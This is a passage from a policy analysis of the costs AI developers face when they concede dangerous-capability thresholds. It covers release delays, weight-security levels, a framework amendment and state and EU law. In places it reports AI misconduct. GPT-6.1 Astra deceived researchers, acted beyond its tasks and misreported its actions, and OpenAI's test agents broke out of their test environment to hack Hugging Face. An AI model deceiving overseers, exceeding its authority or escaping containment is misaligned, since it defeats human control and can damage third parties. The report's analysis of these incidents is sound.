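OpenAI's explanations for the slowdown changed somewhat. In mid-August, it cited both the July incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 1 September, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks after the incident to harden its training systems. The system card gives the same order, with strict controls after the incident and the finding about Astra "soon after".

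An estimate should therefore leave out most of the two-week pause. It should also leave out the cost of the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack, which outside experts put at $4 million to $15 million, according to Forlini. The finding did delay some Astra work and the release of the cyber functions, and it led to extra monitoring. It probably also accounts for part of the hold on the largest run. That hold mainly delayed later models, since the run was for future versions of Astra.

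### Was 27 days a low price?

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after conceding its top threshold as a precaution. The finding probably delayed the release by less than that, because OpenAI was still evaluating Astra in early August and would have needed some of the month to finish testing and prepare the launch anyway. OpenAI hasn't published its original release date, but if it was 20 August, for example, the total delay from all causes was 14 days.

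In practice, OpenAI's response was less disruptive than the halt to development in its written framework would suggest. OpenAI introduced new controls at once, stopped the work that didn't meet them and let the rest continue. It also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. The disruption from conceding the Critical threshold therefore depends heavily on how quickly a developer can write and meet its own requirements.

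OpenAI had several advantages that another company might lack. It had been improving its cyber safeguards since the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The July incident had already forced it to strengthen its research systems. It also kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous best model, and continued to work on customer products.

OpenAI also could not have served every customer who wanted Astra sooner. Eight days after the release, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra had strained the company's computing capacity so much that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. When computing capacity is that scarce, turning away one group of customers frees capacity for another, so a restriction costs the company less than the value of the sales it blocks.

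But some of the burden continues after release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring customers' use of Astra for misalignment comes "with significant compute cost". The 20% estimate covers internal work, and the figure for customers could be quite different. Legitimate users also faced the interruptions OpenAI had warned about.

The length of the delay, 27 days, is also known only in hindsight. On 18 August, OpenAI's executives had no estimate of how long the new procedures would delay its work. 杨 reported for a Chinese financial news site, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, that Mia Glaese, who is responsible for safety and alignment, said the company was still far from normal. Astra was on sale sixteen days later. To judge whether cost influenced a finding, we need to know how long a delay managers expected when they made it. In early August, they could reasonably have feared one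 much longer than 27 days.

### A longer restriction on Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access more severely. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public model of the same class. Axios described Fable 5 as a safer version of Mythos and quoted Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, calling it "deliberately more conservative".

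Ordinary customers therefore waited six to ten weeks, depending on the date in April, for a model that Anthropic already considered useful enough to give to partners. Anthropic gave up most of the extra income that a general release would have brought in those weeks. Some large customers may have signed contracts in June instead, but Anthropic could not recover the missed income from monthly subscribers and companies that pay by use.

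OpenAI also limited access before general sales, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported, but it planned to do so for only days. More of its delay came before the launch. Anthropic's approach at least gave it partners who could use the model, and possibly pay for it, while it prepared the public version.

The model's dangerous capabilities may not account for the whole gap between April and June. A developer short of computing power might limit a large new model to a few customers anyway. It would also need time to test the public version. An auditor could check this by asking when Anthropic had enough capacity for a general release, and whether anything other than the safeguards was still unfinished on that date.

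### When poor alignment causes the delay

A developer can also delay a model because it behaves badly, whatever its level of dangerous capability. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but it cancelled the launch in late September. The model had tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and on tests of whether it reported its actions properly.

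Critical capability alone cannot explain the cancellation, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at that level weeks earlier. Classifying GPT-6.1 Astra as Critical too would have added little cost, since most of the safeguards already existed. Some coverage still attributed it to capability, including the headline of KSBY's *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (2026), although the summary below that headline referred to "concerning autonomous behaviors".

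The two causes are still connected. OpenAI says that models with Astra's hacking ability need a very high standard of alignment because they could cause serious damage even without a malicious user. A Critical finding may therefore make it harder for a model to pass its alignment tests. The Critical finding caused part of GPT-6.1 Astra's delay only if OpenAI would have released a less capable model with the same test results, and OpenAI has not said whether it would have.

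The company can settle the question by showing which test results it requires at each capability level. Otherwise, an auditor should keep alignment delays separate and report the attributable part as a range. OpenAI replaced the cancelled model with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, a delay of roughly two to six weeks, depending on the original October date. Anywhere from none to all of that delay could be attributable. OpenAI's stricter requirements are slowing its releases more generally, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, and the same problem will arise with later models.

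### A formula for the cost of delay

A developer can estimate the cost of a complete delay as:

cost of delay = (*d* × *g* × *k*) + *c* + *w*

- *d* is the number of days of delay that the concession causes.
- *g* is the extra profit per day that the new model would have earned, compared with continuing to sell the old one.
- *k* is the share of that profit that the developer never recovers, from 0 to 1.
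- *c* is the future profit from customers who leave for good because of the delay.
- *w* is the cost of staff and computers that the delay leaves idle.

For a partial restriction, *g* should include only the profit from the customers or functions that the developer withholds. Vetting costs come on top.

The value of *k* depends on whether the delay also pushes back the model's replacement. Suppose a model would earn an extra $5 million a day for 180 days, or $900 million in total, and its release slips by 27 days. If the replacement still arrives on its original date, the developer loses 27 days of sales, worth $135 million, and *k* is 1. If the replacement also slips by 27 days, the model still earns its full $900 million, but 27 days later. At 10% interest a year, that delay costs about $6.7 million, so *k* is about 0.05. In this case, later models also start late, and the estimate has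 to include their losses.

Delay is more expensive when models are replaced quickly. A developer has to earn back the cost of training before the next model replaces the current one, so each day on the market has to bring in more. The following table assumes a constant total extra profit of $900 million and a fixed replacement date.

| Days until replacement | Extra profit per day | Cost of a 27-day delay | Share of total profit |
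|---|---|---|---|
| 730 | $1.2 million | $33 million | 4% |
| 365 | $2.5 million | $67 million | 7% |
| 180 | $5 million | $135 million | 15% |
| 75 | $12 million | $324 million | 36% |

The last row is close to what happened with Astra. About 75 days passed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI had originally planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra even sooner. The table probably overstates the loss somewhat, since customers who are slow to switch keep paying for the older model. But it may understate the loss if a model earns the most in its first weeks, before competitors catch up.

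To judge whether cost might have influenced a finding, *d* should be the delay that the developer expected at the time. Suppose managers think there is a 50% chance that conceding will delay the 180-day model by 27 days, a 30% chance of 84 days, and a 20% chance that they will never be able to release it:

(50% × 27) + (30% × 84) + (20% × 180) ≈ 75 days

At $5 million a day, and with a fixed replacement date, managers who expect a delay of about 75 days expect to lose about $375 million, even if the delay turns out to be 27 days and the loss $135 million. A developer that has already taken a model through the process has less reason to fear the worst outcome. The best evidence for *d* is the internal release schedule from the day before the finding, along with any later forecasts that managers saw before they made the finding final.

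## Pricing the protection of model weights

Classifiers, vetting and staged release do not constrain someone running a stolen copy of the model, so conceding a threshold also raises the security requirements. These can apply while the model is still in training, before it has brought in any revenue.

A thief also avoids most of the expense of making a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Developers have a commercial reason to protect an investment of that size, so they would pay for much of their security even without conceding a threshold.

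### Five levels of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers each level should stop. These levels are separate from Anthropic's ASLs, despite the similar name.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it takes |
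|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login and standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access for fewer people, through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four independent layers of defence |
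| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice still falls short of SL5, and developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

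Developers don't publish which level they have reached. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They argued most about the measures that would harm productivity most. A developer that wants to interpret a high security requirement in a way that is less expensive to meet can therefore probably find a qualified expert to support it.

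### What ASL-3 required

Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal its weights. These attackers included criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees (with exceptions) and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It did not have to stop states that targeted Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. That puts the standard at roughly SL3. Anthropic could largely choose its own measures, but it had to plan independent tests of them and show that any partner hosting the model met the same criteria.

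Anthropic added more than 100 controls, many of them already common at security-conscious companies. The most unusual was a limit on outbound data, which security engineers call an egress bandwidth control. It takes advantage of the size of the weights. A chatbot's answers are short pieces of text, whereas the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a thief has to move far more data than a customer ever receives. If the developer caps the rate at which data can leave the computers that hold the weights, copying them takes a long time:

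minimum copying time = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate of outgoing data

Stealing a hypothetical 2-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second and more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. The slower transfer would give security staff a much better chance of noticing the theft and cutting the connection.

The cap also slows employees who have a good reason to move large files, such as engineers copying a model from one data centre to another. Some experts RAND interviewed thought a developer could impose strict limits with little harm to legitimate work, while others expected severe harm for little protection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it described its limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them until theft became very difficult to complete undetected. The limits at launch therefore probably disrupted work less, and protected the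 weights less, than the later ones would. Anthropic also benefited from setting the limits because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

Another control limits staff access to the weights. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. If a company handles 100 such requests a day and each takes two people 15 minutes, it loses 50 working hours a day, the work of about six full-time employees. Delays to experiments waiting for approval add to the loss.

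Anthropic also required extra reviews of some changes to sensitive code and used Claude to help with the routine ones. It said these measures did not significantly reduce engineering speed, but published no measurements.

The burden of conceding a threshold also depended on whether the developer's controls were ready. If they were, conceding added little further burden. But if Anthropic found that a model needed ASL-3 security and could not provide it, it had to use an interim measure that gave equal assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Failing that, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until the full standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these steps rarely, if ever.

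### Money, speed and displaced work

Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. In May 2025, it put the actual share at 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles. Most of these people would probably have worked there anyway, and Anthropic did not report how many it had added for ASL-3.

Published estimates for higher levels do not seem to exist. RAND observed that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, but it gave no dollar figure for any of them. Anthropic has not published a staffing estimate for ASL-4. An auditor therefore has to build an estimate from the developer's own records:

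attributable cost = extra security spending + (research spending × share of progress lost) + harm from security work left undone

Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees and spends $4 billion a year on research. If a concession raises the share of staff in security from 4% to 6%, the company needs 60 more people, who cost $30 million a year at $500,000 each. If the new controls slow research by 1%, the company loses another $40 million a year, or $400 million if they slow it by 10%. Counting only the security budget would leave out most of the cost of a 10% slowdown. If the estimate already includes the cost of a later release caused by slower research, it should not count that slowdown again.

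Much of the slowdown comes from restricting who can work with the weights. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that a developer should limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Better tools can make the restriction less disruptive, because many researchers need to run or adjust a model but don't need a copy of it. In October 2024, Anthropic was planning research tools that would not give staff direct access to the weights.

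The forum post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security strong enough to stop state attackers would slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot". Researchers who study a model's internal workings would be slowed the most, because they need closer access to the weights than most of their colleagues do.

The third part of the formula, security work left undone, is easy to overlook. ASL-3 seems to have had mixed effects on Anthropic's overall security. It helped the company build up its security staff faster, which was useful against almost any threat. But it also concentrated effort on the weights, and on limits on outbound data in particular. Those limits were a reasonable choice, but they may have taken time from more routine fixes that would have protected customer data and source code as well as the weights. RAND warned that strong protection against one kind of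 attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. An auditor could ask which security projects the company postponed to meet the standard, and whether its security team would otherwise have chosen the same order.

### Why the cost comes in steps

A developer can reach SL3 mostly by hiring people, buying products and enforcing stricter procedures. At SL4, according to RAND, it can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and may have to set up its data centres differently. It also has to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience far more than any earlier level.

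SL5 would change how the whole company works. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted requirements for withstanding an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A developer that followed the draft would:

- train its models and run them internally on a network with no connection to the outside world;
- keep each set of systems with direct access to the weights inside a single building, and carry large transfers out on encrypted drives;
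- vet and monitor staff according to the sensitivity of their work, and require two authorised people for critical operations on the weights;
- work with chipmakers on security features that current AI chips lack.

The single-building rule could prevent a developer from training one model across several sites, at least with current methods. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as an open question, along with whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

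Even with enough money, secure buildings and new chip features take years, which is why the task force behind the draft aims for 2028 or 2029. Suppose a developer expects its models to reach a threshold that requires SL5 in two years, but needs four years to build the protection. When it concedes that a model has reached the threshold, it has to stop for two years, limit the model so severely that the effect is similar, or break its own rule. At the $5 million a day used earlier to price delay, a two-year stop would cost about $3.65 billion.

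Security costs were also uneven under Anthropic's 2025 policy. The thresholds for basic help with CBRN weapons and for automating a junior AI researcher's work both required ASL-3 security. Once Anthropic had paid for ASL-3 because of one threshold, conceding the other would have added little or no security cost, although Anthropic would also have had to write a detailed case about misalignment risks. The next thresholds, a dramatic acceleration of AI research and substantial help for a state's weapons programme, required ASL-4. For AI research, that meant at least enough security to stop states from stealing the weights. The security cost of one more concession could therefore be close to nothing or enough to halt the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in 2026 Anthropic kept ASL-3 as an unconditional commitment for chemical and biological weapons but turned some of its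 more demanding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

Conceding a top-level threshold does not always bring such a jump. OpenAI met its own requirements for Astra within weeks, so the cost depends heavily on which attackers a framework requires the developer to stop. Experts also disagree about whether the highest security levels are worth the cost. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, accepts that stopping sophisticated state attackers is extremely hard, but argues that it is sometimes worth the effort and that weights are a good focus. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach SL5, which would presumably spread the cost beyond any single company.

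Early preparation would also leave a developer with much less left to pay for when it finds that its model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. The task force wants developers to start on the slowest parts of SL5 now, so that they could switch to it within six months of deciding to.

### The footnote of 14 May 2025

A developer can also reduce the cost by changing what the safeguard requires. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote about insiders in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

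Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The company still had to guard against employees who had no such access and could not request it.

Anthropic published the change with its reasons and called it a "minor revision" in its update log. It argued that the main danger from CBRN weapons at this level is that large numbers of people get access to an unguarded model, more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. The few employees able to steal the weights would add little to that risk. For models that automate junior research work, Anthropic said the threat came mainly from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which generally requires no theft.

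The argument about weapons is reasonable if the thief keeps the model private, but weaker if the thief posts it online, where anyone can copy it. The argument about AI research is less convincing, because a rival or a hostile state could use a stolen model to speed up its own work. ASL-3 also had to be enough for every model below the next threshold, including some far more valuable to a thief than Opus 4.

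The revision may also have been more significant than it appears in the log. Anthropic did not say how many employees had this kind of access, or exactly what counts as a system that processes weights. On a broad reading, the exclusion could cover a large share of its technical staff. It could also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, and a control that cannot stop the employee may not stop a hacker using the employee's login. Two-party approval helps against this.

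The timing also drew suspicion. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the policy's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". He considers it more honest to abandon a commitment openly than to change the policy silently just before a release. "Silently" is a little harsh, since Anthropic explained the change in a public changelog, but eight days left outsiders hardly any time to object. A company may also discover in good faith, as it approaches a threshold, that it set a requirement in the wrong place.

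Some critics suspected that Anthropic's controls met the new wording but not the old. No public evidence shows whether they were right. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures too burdensome to keep, or it may have corrected a requirement it already met but thought pointless.

Whatever the motive, an amendment that drops the requirement to protect weights against employees with access can save a developer a lot of money. Suppose the developer needs another 42 days to meet that requirement, and each day of delay costs $5 million. The amendment then saves it $210 million. The developer can still announce that it has conceded the threshold and applied the required safeguards, and customers will see the same label even though the standard is weaker.

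An auditor should therefore compare the wording of the security requirements when capability testing began with the wording on the day of release. If the two differ, the developer's last internal review against the old wording should show what it still had to fix and how long it expected that to take. The estimate of what managers faced when testing began should include the cost of those fixes, even if the amendment meant that the company never paid it.

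## Listing the legal duties that a developer's own finding triggers

When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, no law specifically required an AI developer to follow its own safety framework. California's requirement took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. The European Union regulates the same companies differently. Most of the duties in these laws depend on a company's revenue or the computing power it used to train a model, so they are about the same whatever the company finds about dangerous capabilities. Conceding that a model has crossed a capability threshold adds to these duties mainly by making the safeguards in the developer's own framework legally binding.

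### Duties that do not depend on a finding

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York first defined large developers by the computing they used, then switched to California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

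Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the core of SB 53, a large developer has to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year;
- publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part;
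- send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

The transparency report doesn't belong in the cost attributable to conceding a threshold, because a large developer must produce one even for a model far below every threshold, and writing it takes about as much work either way. A concession does change some of the contents, since the report has to describe general restrictions on the model's use and the steps the developer took under its framework.

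Conceding a threshold doesn't trigger a duty to report an incident, either. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits "critical safety incidents" to four kinds of event, and a model's mere ability to help with an attack is not one of them. Three involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

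A developer's legal duties can depend more on its revenue than on its model's capability. A start-up with $100 million in revenue might train a model above the computing limit and concede that it has crossed a threshold in the company's voluntary safety policy. The start-up would have to provide a basic transparency report and any incident reports, but none of the three laws would require it to apply the safeguards it had promised. A company with $600 million in revenue could face a penalty for breaking the same promise.

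The state laws also define catastrophe more broadly than some developers do. They cover a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. OpenAI's definition of High involves far more harm than that. In principle, OpenAI could correctly find that a model was below High even though it posed a catastrophic risk under these laws. The company would have to describe how it handles that risk, but its High safeguards would not apply.

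### How a promise becomes enforceable

A safety framework consists largely of conditional promises: if a model reaches capability X, the developer will apply safeguard Y. State law makes such a promise enforceable in four steps:

1. The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but leaves the company to choose X and Y.
2. The company publishes its promise.
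3. It tests a model and announces that the model has reached X.
4. Y is now a legal duty, and the state's attorney general can sue if it is missing.

In the third step, the company supplies the fact that a state would find hardest to prove. Without a concession, an attorney general would have to show that the model had reached X, mostly using tests the company designed and ran. OpenAI makes that finding by holistic judgment, which would be hard to challenge in court.

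When the duty arises depends on the exact wording of the promise. If a framework requires safeguards when a model "reaches" a capability, a state can at least argue that the model reached it and the company was wrong. If it requires them when an internal panel "determines" that the model has reached it, the duty may never arise without that determination. The state could still check whether the company ran the tests and reviews it promised, since those promises are binding too.

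Under New York's incident rules, a developer can't gain time by declining to decide whether an incident has occurred. The 72 hours start when it determines that one has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. The state laws have no equivalent rule for capability thresholds.

Precautionary concessions are harder to classify. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the stronger safeguards in cases of doubt, so a law enforcing that policy would have enforced those safeguards too. OpenAI's framework has no such requirement, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that it applied the safeguards voluntarily and broke no promise if one was missing. But that argument would be awkward if the company had already told the public it was treating the model as High under its framework.

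A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. As written, the law seems to allow a company to amend its framework, release a model the next day, and publish the amendment four weeks later. The transparency report, due by the release, might reveal the change earlier, because it would have to describe what the company did under its framework. Anthropic's May 2025 amendment, which it published with its reasons, would probably have met this rule.

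### What each law adds, and the maximum penalty

| Law | What a concession adds | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A legal duty to apply the safeguards promised in the framework | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same duty, under a framework that has to give details | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
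| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same duty, with an annual outside audit of compliance | Law in effect from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | For companies that signed the code, safeguards planned for that level of risk | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

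In the three states, a developer must have its promised safeguards in place when its framework requires them. OpenAI's framework requires misuse safeguards before external release. The transparency report is also due by release, so a developer that releases a model on the day it concedes the threshold has no time to catch up.

The law firm O'Melveny confirms the California penalty and notes that the attorney general enforces it. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while SB 53 was still a bill, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million after Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

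According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Illinois act takes effect at the start of 2027 but postpones some duties, including the audit, until 2028. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also delayed the duty to publish and follow a framework until 2028. A company assessing its Illinois exposure for 2027 would need to check whether the signed act kept that date.

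The total also depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose a company concedes a threshold and releases the model without four safeguards that its framework requires, at a time when all three laws apply in full. If each state treats the release as a single first violation, the company owes at most $3 million. If each missing safeguard counts separately, the maximum rises to $4 million in California and $10 million in each of the other two states:

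$4 million + 2 × ($1 million + 3 × $3 million) = $24 million

Even that is less than the cost of five days' delay at the $5 million a day used earlier.

### The European route

The EU's AI Act also sets a computing threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Leading developers easily exceed the computing threshold, so they have these duties even if they don't concede that a model has dangerous capabilities.

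A developer's own finding matters more under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories define tiers of risk, largely by what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. When a model reaches a tier, the company must apply that tier's safeguards and can proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It explains that judgment in a report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time it puts the model on the EU market.

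The Act has no direct equivalent of California's duty to comply with a framework. A signatory to the code that concedes that its model has reached a risk tier but omits the safeguards risks a fine, because it may have failed to reduce systemic risk as Article 55 requires. The Commission can consider the company's commitments under the code when it sets the amount. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €15 million if turnover is below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

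A below-threshold finding also protects a developer less in Europe. The developer must reduce systemic risk whatever it decides about its own tiers, and the Commission can test the model itself. If the Commission finds a serious risk that the developer missed or played down, it can require safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that expects such a test gains little by denying a capability that the Commission is likely to find.

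### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the preset score on all three of OpenAI's main hacking tests: competition puzzles, attacks on real web applications, and a multi-step attack on a simulated network. OpenAI had found the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, too inconsistent for High. On the web test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the old model scored 87% and the new one 90%.

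OpenAI considered strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High, because the tests left out conditions such as active defenders. It could not rule out High, however, so it announced that it was "activating the associated safeguards". These included the misuse classifiers that sent some customers' requests to an older model.

The watchdog, the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI lacked safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI's framework requires these safeguards when the company makes large-scale internal use of a model at High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the requirement only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reported both arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s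 claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

| | Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards? | High capability in cybersecurity | High capability in cybersecurity together with long-range autonomy |
| Did the model meet the condition? | Yes, because OpenAI treated it as High | No, because tests and expert judgment did not show long-range autonomy |
| Did OpenAI break SB 53? | Yes, by releasing the model without the safeguards | No, because the framework did not require them |

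OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a safety policy, because a model that can hack but loses track of long tasks is less likely to do serious damage by itself. The reading is weaker as an account of what OpenAI had promised, because the company explained the extra condition in the safety report it released with the model instead of amending the framework beforehand. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

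OpenAI also handled uncertainty unevenly. It could not be sure that the model had High hacking ability but assumed it did. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it relied on substitute tests and concluded that the model lacked that ability. The Midas Project doubted this conclusion because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. If OpenAI had treated autonomy as cautiously as hacking, the safeguards would probably have applied under its own interpretation too.

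The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation since. The case therefore sets no precedent on whether a company can explain on release day what an ambiguous promise meant, or on what penalty it would face if it can't.

### California's later lawsuit

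California sued OpenAI on 16 November, mainly over a different matter (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August into the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. He served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

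The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI, under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, of failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations, and they centre on the security of OpenAI's tests, so the lawsuit does not settle the earlier argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. But it does show that a developer can face more than the penalties in SB 53. California is also seeking a court order, which could restrict how OpenAI tests its models and cost far more than $1 million.

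The Hugging Face hack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED described how the models exploited an unknown flaw and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to events that cause harm, and an attack that injures nobody can easily fall outside them. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack and later proposed stricter rules. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, warned in Fortune (2026) that competitors might find the cost of such rules harder to absorb.

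### Do these laws reward silence?

OpenAI's critics could accuse it of breaking SB 53 because it had conceded the cybersecurity threshold for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company could probably have defended a below-threshold finding, since it did not think its three tests were enough to establish High capability. Neither reading of the framework would then have required the missing safeguards. OpenAI's more cautious view of the model's hacking ability exposed it to a legal claim that a less cautious company would have avoided.

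A concession can also become evidence in later litigation. California's complaint calls the Hugging Face attack foreseeable because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous", and cites the company's long record of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. After a future incident, a lawyer could use a formal finding of High or Critical capability in the same way.

Vague promises are also safer for the company. A developer that promises "two-person approval for every copy of the weights" breaks its framework the first time one employee copies them alone, whereas it could defend almost any arrangement as "appropriate access controls." Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically asks a company to adopt a plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it, and change it as needed. A company can therefore lower its legal exposure for every future concession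 by rewriting the plan once in vaguer terms.

There is little evidence that this is already happening. Anthropic loosened some of its commitments in February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law influenced the decision.

The laws also make it risky for a developer to withhold test results. A large developer has to summarise its tests and their results at every release, even when it finds that the model is below the threshold. If OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three hacking tests and then placed it below High, the Midas Project would have had a different and perhaps more damaging complaint. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

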